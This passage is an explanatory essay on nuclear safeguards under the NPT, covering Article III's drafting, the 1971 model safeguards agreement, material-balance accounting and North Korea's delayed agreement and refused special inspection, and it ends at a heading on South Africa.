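# Accepting inspections as an entry condition: nuclear safeguards agreements, the Additional Protocol, and lessons for an international AI body

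## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of a state that joins

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It has 191 member states, nearly every state in the world, according to *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (Việt Nam News, 2026). India, Israel and Pakistan are the best-known non-members. Most members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors verify this. The first promise takes effect when a state joins, but the state settles the terms of inspection afterwards.

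The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, traces the Agency to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, after which the United States, and then the Soviet Union and France, supplied research reactors to other countries. Some of these reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. The Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, therefore gives it two jobs. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology, and it ensures, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The accounting, reporting and inspection involved in the second job are called safeguards.

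The IAEA is older than the NPT and is not a party to it, and a state can belong to one without the other. Pakistan was already an IAEA member when it stayed out of the NPT. Its delegate explained to a conference in 1968 that IAEA membership does not oblige a state to open its plants to the Agency's inspectors, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), the standard history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks. The standard NPT inspection agreement also has a clause on how treaty members outside the IAEA should reimburse the Agency for inspecting them.

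Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and remains one even if it later tests a device. Article I forbids the five to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them, and Article II forbids the other members to receive or make them.

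The treaty requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Many of them resented this during the negotiations, and in December 1967 the United States and the United Kingdom offered to let the IAEA inspect their own nuclear plants as well, except where national security was involved. All five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty have since signed voluntary agreements, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, but these cover only selected civilian sites.

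### Article III, paragraph by paragraph

The inspection duty is in Article III. (The wording below follows UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes.)

Under paragraph 1, each non-nuclear-weapon state that is a party "undertakes to accept safeguards, as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated" with the IAEA. These safeguards cover all natural uranium, thorium, enriched uranium and plutonium in every peaceful nuclear activity on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The agreement sets out who reports what and where inspectors may go, and the IAEA approved a standard text for it in 1971. The word "peaceful" leaves a gap, because a reactor that drives a submarine is a military use but not a weapon. Timerbaev, who negotiated the article for the Soviet Union, recounts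 in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the American delegation put this to the Soviets in a statement and that Moscow accepted it.

Paragraph 2 restricts what every party may supply, including the five nuclear-weapon states. No party may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce enriched or fissile material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. This applies even if the buyer is outside the treaty. In that case, Shaker notes, the safeguards have to cover only what the supplier sent and any material produced with it, so the rest of the country's nuclear programme can remain closed to inspectors. Timerbaev reports that a number of specialists regard this as an omission, since India, Pakistan and Israel could import under the rule while refusing inspection of everything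 else. The main exporters did not tighten the rule among themselves until 1992–93.

Under paragraph 3, safeguards must not hamper a country's economic or technological development or its nuclear trade. Timerbaev attributes this provision to West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland, whose industries worried about interference and about spying by inspectors.

Paragraph 4 sets the timetable and allows states to conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", a phrase that mattered a great deal in the drafting.

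### The timetable

The treaty sets one deadline for starting to negotiate the safeguards agreement and another for bringing it into force. The first states to join had to start negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force. That happened on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA circular that announced it, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), so the 180 days ended on 1 September 1970. A state that joins after that date must start negotiating by the day it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession, the formal document by which it becomes a party. In both cases, the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

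Norland, an invented country with no nuclear weapons, deposits its instrument of accession on 1 March 2027. Under Article IX, the treaty binds it that same day.

| | State that joined at the beginning | Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty binds the state | 5 March 1970 | 1 March 2027 |
| Last day to start negotiating | 1 September 1970 | 1 March 2027 |
| Agreement due in force, if talks start on the last day | 1 March 1972 | 1 September 2028 |

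The eighteen months run from the start of negotiations, not from joining. If Norland opens talks early, say on 1 December 2026, its agreement is also due earlier, on 1 June 2028. If it does not open talks until 1 March 2029, it will have been in breach of the starting deadline for two years, but on a literal reading the eighteen months will only just have begun. The treaty also does not define what counts as starting to negotiate.

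Between March 2027 and September 2028, Norland is a full member of the treaty but does not yet have an agreement that allows inspections. The ban on making nuclear weapons and the Article IV right to develop peaceful nuclear energy both apply to it from the first day.

### Three things people mean by an "entry condition"

The common description of inspections as a condition of joining the NPT is imprecise, because an "entry condition" can be any of three things, which work quite differently.

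- A **condition of admission** is a requirement that a state must meet before it becomes a member. If Norland had to have its inspection agreement in force before anyone accepted its instrument, that would be a condition of admission.
- A **duty after joining** binds a state once it is a member, usually by a deadline.
- A **condition of supply** is a requirement that exporters set before they sell technology or material, whatever the treaty says about membership.

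The safeguards duty in Article III applies only after a state has joined, since its first and fourth paragraphs cover states "Party to the Treaty". Article IX, which governs entry, opens the treaty to all states and lets any state that did not sign at the start accede "at any time". The treaty sets up no admissions body or vote, and it gives the depositary governments (Washington, London and Moscow) no power to ask about safeguards before they accept the document by which a state joins. Paragraph 2 of Article III does set a minimum safeguards condition for nuclear supply, and exporters may demand more, but a state that never buys anything nuclear can join without meeting that condition.

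A state may still choose to negotiate its safeguards agreement before it ratifies the treaty. Shaker points out that some governments avoided the deadlines this way. The non-nuclear-weapon members of Euratom, the nuclear agency of what was then the six-country Common Market, did this. Euratom had its own inspectors, and these members signed the treaty but held back ratification until the IAEA had written inspection rules they could accept. The treaty did not require this precaution. Bunn, who was on the American delegation, thinks it gave them a good deal of leverage over the rules.

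### Why the drafters put inspections after joining

Before the NPT, the IAEA already worked by separate agreements, which applied safeguards to particular plants and materials rather than to whole countries. The rules were in an IAEA document, INFCIRC/66, whose 1968 version appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The rules took legal effect only when a safeguards agreement that incorporated them entered into force. Inspectors came in if the Agency had supplied the item, if the parties to a supply deal had asked the Agency to take over the checking, or if a state had volunteered an activity of its own. Safeguards then followed the material, including any plutonium that a safeguarded reactor produced. A country with one imported reactor under safeguards and one home-built reactor outside them was breaking no rules, and inspectors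 saw only the imported one.

The NPT drafters widened the coverage to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material and kept the separate agreement as the means of applying safeguards. Some further instrument was hard to avoid because the IAEA was not a party to the treaty. But the agreement could still have been required before a state joined, and the quarrel over Euratom explains why it was not.

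Negotiation of the treaty began in 1965, after China's first nuclear test, as Goldschmidt recalls in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The first American draft, of August 1965, asked members only to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent system, which meant Euratom. The first Soviet draft had no safeguards article. The Soviet Union later insisted on IAEA inspection, above all in West Germany, and regarded Euratom's inspections as allies checking allies. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, in their plants. When the two superpowers submitted matching drafts of the whole treaty on 24 August 1967, they left Article III, the safeguards article, blank.

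Several proposed compromises had failed by then. The most interesting in hindsight is an American text that William Foster, head of the US delegation, gave his Soviet counterpart in March 1967. As Timerbaev reproduces it, the text gave countries under another inspection system up to three years to arrange for the IAEA to verify that system or something close to it. It also included a fallback: if they reached no agreement in that time, they were to accept the IAEA's own safeguards. Moscow had rejected the idea of a transition period, and the West German government also turned the text down, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, found it acceptable.

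Timerbaev broke the deadlock with an idea he raised with Bunn on an outing in the mountains above Montreux. The treaty would contain "agreements about agreements", obliging the non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, singly or together, but leaving the terms open. Euratom's members could then negotiate later, as a group, over how much the IAEA would inspect itself and how much it would only check Euratom's work. Neither delegation had authority to offer this. Bunn writes that each therefore reported the draft to its capital as the other side's proposal. After more months of argument among the NATO allies, the finished article went to the Geneva disarmament conference on 18 January 1968.

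According to these two accounts, the drafters postponed a dispute they could not settle, rather than weighing admission conditions against later duties. The deadline was meant to keep the postponement from lasting forever. The Soviet Union wanted a short deadline so that West Germany would soon be under inspection, and the three years in the Western proposals became eighteen months. The drafters already had a model in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and has a similar timetable. The US State Department thought eighteen months was enough, judging by the many agreements the IAEA had already negotiated.

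That judgement seems to Shaker to have been based on the assumption that the old rules would be enough. Those rules could be extended to a whole country, as they were in the agreement Mexico concluded with the IAEA in September 1968 to satisfy the Tlatelolco treaty. But the industrial states wanted something lighter, and an IAEA committee with more than fifty countries taking part worked on a new model from June 1970 to March 1971. It finished six months after the deadline for starting negotiations. For that reason, Shaker would count the periods from March 1971, which is fair to the governments concerned but departs from the treaty's text.

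### If the deadline passes

The treaty attaches no consequence to concluding a safeguards agreement late. A late state keeps its membership and its rights, and no default safeguards take effect in the meantime. Shaker writes that safeguards under the NPT are "not automatic", because a state has to approach the Agency, even if it has no nuclear material. He has no doubt that a state that misses the deadline breaches the treaty. At the end of the 1970s, he also found that the delays up to then seemed to have led to no serious problems, but some delays after he wrote lasted decades.

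If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body of member states. The Board then reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. This procedure cannot start if a state never concludes an agreement, because inspectors work under that agreement for NPT purposes and have nothing to report without it.

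The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and a final document needs unanimity. The 2026 conference ended without one, as those of 2015 and 2022 had, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. The other members mostly respond to late safeguards agreements with appeals. In a working paper for the conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties urged the states without an agreement to conclude one, and the European Union (2026) called on them to do so "without further delay". Very few states still lacked one by then, since UNODA had counted agreements in force with 188 parties at the end of 2024.

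The suppliers' duty is the only provision with some practical force. If Norland wants a reactor or fuel from another member, safeguards must cover the material first, whatever stage its negotiations have reached. The rule has no effect on Norland if it has no reactor and no plans for one.

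## The standard safeguards agreement of 1971

Article III leaves the terms of inspection to each state's agreement with the IAEA, but since 1971 the Agency has based these agreements on one model text, INFCIRC/153 ("INFCIRC" is short for "information circular"). Most states accept it with few changes. An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because it covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever the material came from.

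### How the committee wrote the model

The Director General sent member states a first draft on 11 March 1970, within a week of the treaty's entry into force. According to Fischer's history of the IAEA, the Secretariat prepared it after exploratory talks with Finland, which was eager to conclude its own agreement. The draft adapted INFCIRC/66, the older rules for single plants and shipments, but the 31 replies showed that an adaptation would not be enough. The treaty's preamble refers to safeguarding the flow of nuclear material with instruments "at certain strategic points". Industrial states cared about this phrase because an inspector who takes readings at a few agreed points learns less about a factory than one who can go anywhere in it.

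In April 1970 the Board of Governors set up a committee open to every IAEA member, whether or not it had joined the NPT. Fischer counts 48 participating states, slightly fewer than Shaker does. Roehrlich notes in *Negotiating Verification* (2018) that India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa took an active part, although they had little or no intention of signing the treaty.

Werner Ungerer, who represented West Germany, was one of five delegates who wrote short articles for *Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971). He recalls that states with few nuclear activities wanted to finish quickly, because they had already ratified the treaty and were bound by its deadlines. States with large nuclear industries were still holding back ratification, and those outside Euratom wanted the same treatment as Euratom's members. Countries that had not signed the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it.

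The industrial states got most of the limits they asked for. In routine inspections, inspectors may visit only strategic points agreed in advance, and their time is capped. The Agency may request only the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets, and a state can refuse an individual inspector. Euratom's members also confined safeguards to nuclear material, whereas the old rules had also covered plant and equipment.

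Japan wanted to go further and proposed that the IAEA check only whether a state was controlling its material, without verifying the state's findings. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that the Agency make its own measurements, and they prevailed. Under paragraph 7 of the model, the Agency verifies the findings of the state's accounting system, and its work includes "independent measurements and observations". Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another of the five delegates, defended the reliance on national systems. He argued that the Agency did not have the resources to keep the accounts itself, and that trying to do so would have meant more intrusion into the plants.

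South Africa proposed limiting inspectors to the material a state had reported. The Hungarian delegate objected that each state could then decide what to declare, and most delegations rejected the proposal. But the committee gave the Agency little help in finding unreported material. Kratzer argued that the Agency should receive as much information as possible, but he lost. The delegates also deleted the definition of "verification" from the glossary, which Roehrlich considers typical of how they left disputed points open. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote in 1971 that, partly for lack of time, delegates had not always shared the same understanding of what they were agreeing to.

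The committee finished on 10 March 1971, after 82 meetings. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), its chairman had told the press in February that it had reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote. Governments could open talks before the text was final. The IAEA (1971) records that the Board authorised the Director General to negotiate from partial versions, first on 28 July 1970 and again in February 1971. The first authorisation came five weeks before the treaty's deadline for starting negotiations.

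The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the corrected edition of INFCIRC/153. Most of its 116 paragraphs begin with "The Agreement should provide", so it is a set of drafting instructions, not an agreement that a government could sign. The Secretariat turned the instructions into a standard draft in 1974, but states were already following them closely by then. For example, paragraph 25 of the instructions covers entry into force, and Iran's agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974 under its own Article 25, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

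### What a state accepts

Suppose that Norland, the invented country that joined the treaty in March 2027, brings its agreement into force on 1 September 2028, the last day the treaty allows. The model then sets these dates:

| Step | Paragraph | Date for Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement enters into force, when the IAEA receives written notice that Norland has met its own legal requirements | 25 | 1 September 2028 |
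| Date whose stocks the initial report must describe | 62 | 30 September 2028 |
| Last day to send the initial report | 62 | 30 October 2028 |
| Target for the subsidiary arrangements | 40 | 30 November 2028 |

Under paragraphs 7 and 32, Norland first needs a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. The system divides nuclear plants into material balance areas. An area may be a whole plant or part of one, as long as the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. Operators keep records for at least five years, and under paragraph 63 the state reports changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of each month.

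Norland writes the initial report, which lists all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. Inspectors can check this list, and the IAEA builds its own inventory from it. As a concession to exporting countries, the list excludes uranium still in mining or ore processing. Norland must still tell the IAEA when it imports such material or exports it to another non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under paragraphs 42 to 48, Norland also gives the IAEA design information about each plant, including its purpose, capacity and location, the layout of important equipment and the route that nuclear material takes through it. For existing plants, Norland provides this information while it discusses the subsidiary arrangements with the IAEA. For a new plant, it must do so "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the subsidiary arrangements set the exact time limit. Paragraph 8 lets Norland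 keep especially sensitive drawings in the country for inspectors to study there. The IAEA uses the design information to choose the balance areas and strategic points, and it may send inspectors to check that the plant matches its description.

Subsidiary arrangements are the detailed working rules for applying the agreement. Both sides must make "every effort" to bring them into force within 90 days, and a later date needs the consent of both. Paragraph 40 entitles the IAEA to start applying safeguards to the listed material as soon as the agreement is in force, even if the arrangements are not ready. Until the arrangements specify the strategic points, paragraph 76 gives inspectors checking the initial report access to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. A state that delays over the details therefore leaves inspectors with wider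 access. The treaty's own deadline has no such consequence behind it, because a state that never concludes a safeguards agreement keeps inspectors out altogether.

Once the arrangements are in force, routine inspectors have access only to the strategic points and the records. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and paragraph 84 allows it to make some routine visits unannounced. Paragraph 80 caps the routine inspection time in each state per year. Each reactor adds 50 person-days to the cap. A plutonium plant adds 30 times the square root of its stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, with a minimum of 450 person-days. For a plant with about 100 kg, the formula gives roughly 300, so the minimum applies, which is enough for one inspector to be there every day of the year. Actual inspection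 time may be much lower, depending partly on how good the national accounting system is.

The model also covers the gap the treaty left for naval reactors. Under paragraph 14, a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. It must tell the Agency how much material is involved, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Fischer adds that the committee treated enrichment and reprocessing as not intrinsically military. A state therefore cannot put a complete fuel cycle outside safeguards by calling it naval.

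### A material balance

Material accounting works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. Suppose Norland has a small plant that makes plutonium fuel, and that the plant is a single balance area. Paragraph 67 lists the entries in the report:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 100.0 |
| Receipts | + 12.0 |
| Shipments | − 8.0 |
| Book inventory at the end | 104.0 |
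| Physical inventory at the end | 103.2 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.8 |

Paragraph 111 defines material unaccounted for as the book inventory minus the physical inventory. The difference is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted material. Powder settles in equipment, solutions stay in pipes, and every scale and chemical analysis has some error. The figure can also be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained material. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA therefore states its limits of accuracy along with the amount.

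Whether 0.8 kg is worrying depends on how well the plant measures. Suppose that each of the four measured quantities has a random error of 0.3 per cent (one standard deviation), and that the errors are independent. In kilograms, they are 0.300 for the opening stock, 0.036 for receipts, 0.024 for shipments and 0.310 for the closing stock. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

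√(0.300² + 0.036² + 0.024² + 0.310²) ≈ 0.43 kg

The missing 0.8 kg is a little under two standard deviations. If inspectors set their threshold at two standard deviations, about 0.87 kg, the plant would narrowly pass. With measurement errors of 0.1 per cent, the combined error would be 0.14 kg, and the missing 0.8 kg would be more than five standard deviations. Measurement error could hardly explain a difference that large, so inspectors would have to look for another cause.

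The second yardstick is the "significant quantity", the amount the IAEA assumes a beginner would need for a first bomb. Fischer gives it as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium enriched above 90 per cent. INFCIRC/153 refers to "significant quantities" in paragraph 28 but gives no number. Norland's shortfall is a tenth of the plutonium figure, so it would take ten such balances in a row to suggest that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. Random errors should fall on both sides of zero, so a run of losses suggests another cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument, a build-up in the pipes or someone removing plutonium, though the accounts alone do not show which.

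Nuclear material is harder to safeguard by accounting alone at a large plant, because the amount needed for a bomb does not grow with the size of the plant. In 1967 the IAEA tested its methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, where ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent reactor fuel. Less than 0.3 per cent of the throughput was unaccounted for, which is a good result, but a plant with a 0.3 per cent shortfall would be missing 8 kg after processing about 2,700 kg of plutonium. Paragraph 29 therefore adds containment and surveillance to the accounts, which in practice means seals and cameras (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). A camera can show that nobody opened a store even when the measurements are too rough to show whether material is missing.

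The 8 kg figure is open to dispute. Fischer traces it to a UN study of the mid-1960s and reports that many people believe a moderately advanced country could now make a bomb with less. A lower figure would require more inspections and money, and would make the Agency's detection goal harder to meet. The IAEA also used to decide how often to inspect by the amount of material in each plant rather than in the whole country. Before 1991, Iraq held more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but it was divided between two reactors at the same research centre, each with less than a significant quantity. Inspectors came twice a year. Fischer calculates that counting the uranium together would have meant at least four visits a year.

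### Special inspections and the Board's powers

Routine inspections cover only what the state has declared. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers its information "not adequate" to fulfil its responsibilities. Inspectors may then ask to see places the state never declared.

The Agency and the state must first consult, and under paragraph 77 the extra access requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. That could take a long time, so paragraph 18 provides a faster route. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" to verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending. Fischer concludes that special inspections have no geographical limit within the state.

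If the state still refuses, the Board can act under paragraph 19 if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to prove that the state diverted anything. It may then report to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute also allows the Agency to cut off assistance, take back material it supplied and suspend a member's rights, but none of these steps lets inspectors enter by force. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Paragraph 22 excludes the Board's finding from arbitration.

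These powers are strong on paper, though Ungerer told the committee that special inspections were the "most delicate area" of the whole process. According to Fischer, the IAEA made no special inspection of an undeclared location before the Gulf War of 1991, and Roehrlich finds that it has almost never made special inspections since. Requesting one tells the public that the Agency doubts the state's word. The Agency also has to know where to look, and until 1991 governments were reluctant to share intelligence with it.

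### The case for and against a model text

A published model agreement lets a government see what joining would require before it joins. This mattered in 1971 because West Germany and Japan had made ratification depend on the inspection terms. Ungerer thought that failure in the committee would have impeded ratification in several countries, or even made it impossible. His government had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but its refusal to ratify until it knew the terms makes his claim credible.

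The evidence on how quickly states concluded agreements is mixed. Finland and Austria had initialled agreements by the time the five delegates wrote in 1971, and Fischer reports 29 agreements under negotiation by 30 June of that year. The Agency probably could not have handled so many at once without a standard text. But 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the treaty by March 1971, and most of them had to bring an agreement into force by about the end of February 1972. At best, about half were in talks eight months before that deadline. Iran ratified before the treaty entered into force, but its agreement was more than two years late.

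A model agreement removes arguments about wording, but wording was only one cause of delay. The Board still has to approve each agreement, the government has to sign it, and in many countries parliament has to ratify it or pass new laws. Partly for this reason, Euratom's agreement entered into force nearly four years after signature. A model agreement also does little to speed up a government that sees no reason to hurry. Some states with hardly any nuclear material took decades to complete this process, although the IAEA offered them a small quantities protocol that suspended most of the safeguards procedures.

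The model agreement produced less equal treatment than its uniform wording suggests. Japan feared discrimination and wanted an agreement virtually identical to Euratom's. It obtained a similar protocol on cooperation with its national inspectors, on condition that it built a system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators maintained that the special arrangements for Euratom and Japan were made for purely technical and organisational reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the arrangements were needed to secure ratification. Countries with less bargaining power had little chance of similar terms. Imai noted in 1971 that the committee had left a great deal to the subsidiary arrangements, and some of the bargaining moved there too.

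The most serious objection to copying a model agreement is that every copy inherits its mistakes. Iraq's undeclared programme showed this in 1991. Routine inspections of declared material could not have detected it, and the same limits on routine access applied in other states with comprehensive agreements. The text was only partly to blame, because paragraph 2 covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, declared or not, and the committee had refused to confine inspectors to what states reported. Copying also gave the Agency the power to make special inspections under every comprehensive agreement, and it could use that power once it was ready to.

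According to the IAEA, some of the remedies were possible under the existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, so the Board approved a second model in 1997 to provide it. The Board could adopt that model at a single meeting, but paragraph 23 requires both parties to consent to any amendment of an existing agreement, so the Agency had to ask each state separately to accept the new powers.

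## North Korea and South Africa: joining with a nuclear programme

Under the 1971 model agreement, inspectors start from the state's own list of its nuclear material. South Africa and North Korea, which both had secret programmes, brought agreements of this kind into force within seven months of each other. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, soon after giving up its nuclear weapons, and its agreement entered into force 68 days later. North Korea had joined in December 1985, the year before its new reactor started up, but took more than six years to bring its agreement into force.

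### Six years without an agreement

According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea already had a 1977 agreement with the agency. It was of the older type and covered only a small research reactor and a laboratory assembly for studying chain reactions. The Soviet Union had supplied the reactor. North Korea also hoped to buy full-size nuclear power stations from Moscow but never received them. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) cites widespread reports that Moscow made NPT membership a condition of supply. North Korea met that condition as soon as it joined, before it had agreed anything with the inspectors.

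Article III required talks to start by the day of accession, 12 December 1985, and the agreement to enter into force within eighteen months, by 12 June 1987. Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004) traces the first missed deadline to the IAEA sending North Korea the wrong form of agreement. Nobody noticed until the North Koreans rejected it as a violation of their sovereignty, and by the time the Agency sent the correct form, the eighteen months were over. Another eighteen months passed without an agreement. The IAEA allowed this extra time without objection, according to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006), although the treaty does not provide for a second period.

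The mistake explains only part of the delay. North Korea's new eighteen-month deadline expired in December 1988, more than three years before it had an agreement. Brookings also blames indifference, saying that the United States prodded the IAEA but the agency took no serious action.

North Korea also began to attach political conditions to signing a safeguards agreement. According to Lehman's *Implications of a North Korean Nuclear Weapons Program* (1993), it at first denied having any uninspected plants, but as outside concern grew it complained of an American nuclear threat. In January 1991 a US official repeated that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty unless they joined a nuclear-armed state in an attack. In September the IAEA's Board called on North Korea to sign, and President Bush announced that he would withdraw land-based and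 naval tactical nuclear weapons from overseas. Later that year the North Korean foreign minister declared the text finished, but his government then linked its signature to the withdrawal of American nuclear forces, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea Nukes*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that when North Korea signed in January 1992, it still blamed the delay on American nuclear arms in South Korea.

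Bush's decision applied worldwide, so it was hardly a reward for one signature. But the delay had given North Korea something to bargain with. According to Brookings, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew argued at a July 1991 meeting against rewarding North Korea for merely keeping its existing promises. He said that once Washington rewarded one country for this, there would be no end to it.

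Work at the Yongbyon nuclear complex continued throughout, as the IAEA and Brookings describe:

| Date | Agreement with the IAEA | Yongbyon |
|---|---|---|
| December 1985 | North Korea joins the NPT | A 5-megawatt reactor is nearing completion |
| 1986 | Eighteen months are running | The reactor starts up, and work begins on one ten times as powerful |
| 1987 | The deadline passes in June | Work begins on a reprocessing plant |
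| Late 1980s | The second eighteen months run out | North Korea tests high explosives of a kind useful for a plutonium bomb |
| 1990 | NPT members criticise the delay at their review conference | North Korea separates plutonium, as it later admits |
| April 1992 | The agreement enters into force | The reprocessing plant is nearly complete |

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. This one was six storeys high and about as long as two football fields, so American satellites could easily see it, but analysts disagreed about its purpose. Some thought it made vinalon, a synthetic fibre. Albright recalls in *Presentations by David Albright* that others considered it too obvious to be real and suspected a decoy. Inspectors could settle the question by going inside and taking samples, but they had no right to do so until the agreement was in force.

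### What the samples showed

The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May, well before the deadline. Until then, Fischer writes, the IAEA officially knew only about the research reactor and the laboratory assembly. The report also listed the 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel plant, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was the reprocessing plant. North Korea also showed inspectors a little under 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990 and had no more.

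Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and by July the results did not fit that account. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two contradictions. The plutonium matched neither the time its fuel had supposedly spent in the reactor nor the waste.

The report refers only to the "characteristics" of the samples, but such comparisons rest on standard physics. In a reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium-239, and some of that absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240. Reprocessing extracts most of the plutonium and leaves traces in the waste, but it does not separate plutonium-239 from plutonium-240, so product and waste from the same fuel should contain the same mixture. If the product contains 2.5 per cent plutonium-240 and the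 traces in the waste contain 1.5 per cent, they come from different fuel, and the state must have separated other plutonium that it has not shown.

Laboratories can also estimate when someone separated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes nearly all the americium that has built up. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is:

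2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This gives about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, samples taken in mid-1992 should all have indicated separation about two years earlier. According to Fischer, the IAEA's analyses showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

Samples like these can show that plutonium is missing from a declaration, but not how much. The IAEA told North Korea that the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms". Only kilograms would have been significant, since a bomb takes 8 kg. To narrow the range, inspectors needed to find the rest of the waste, measure its volume and work out how much plutonium it had once contained.

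### The refused inspection

The search led to two sites at Yongbyon that did not appear in the initial report. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials see the visible part of one, an apparently one-storey building under military control. The Agency later received information that the building had another level below ground. The second site lay across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. American satellite images suggested that both sites were waste stores, and Fischer adds that North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to hide them.

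North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and the IAEA was relying on information from another country. The IAEA replied that it had no interest in non-nuclear military work, but that calling a site military could not exempt it from inspection. After months of talks, Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993, using the IAEA's power to look beyond declared places when a state's information is inadequate.

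The Agency's staff presented their case to the Board later that month. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the Board had never received intelligence from a third party until then. It had previously held that the staff should not use information that only some states could provide. He considers this change more important than the Board's support for the special inspection, which the Agency already had the authority to request.

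On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent". North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and its own "state of semi-war", and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, and Blix replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was breaking its agreement and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the UN Security Council.

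In May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. It accepted some inspections of declared sites, but never the special inspection.

In 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded its 5-megawatt reactor, making it almost impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history. It then left the IAEA and, in October, agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It has since tested several nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. On 18 November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that North Korea had extended its original uranium-enrichment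 plant at Yongbyon, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The IAEA now observes the site mainly by satellite.

### South Africa's ten weeks

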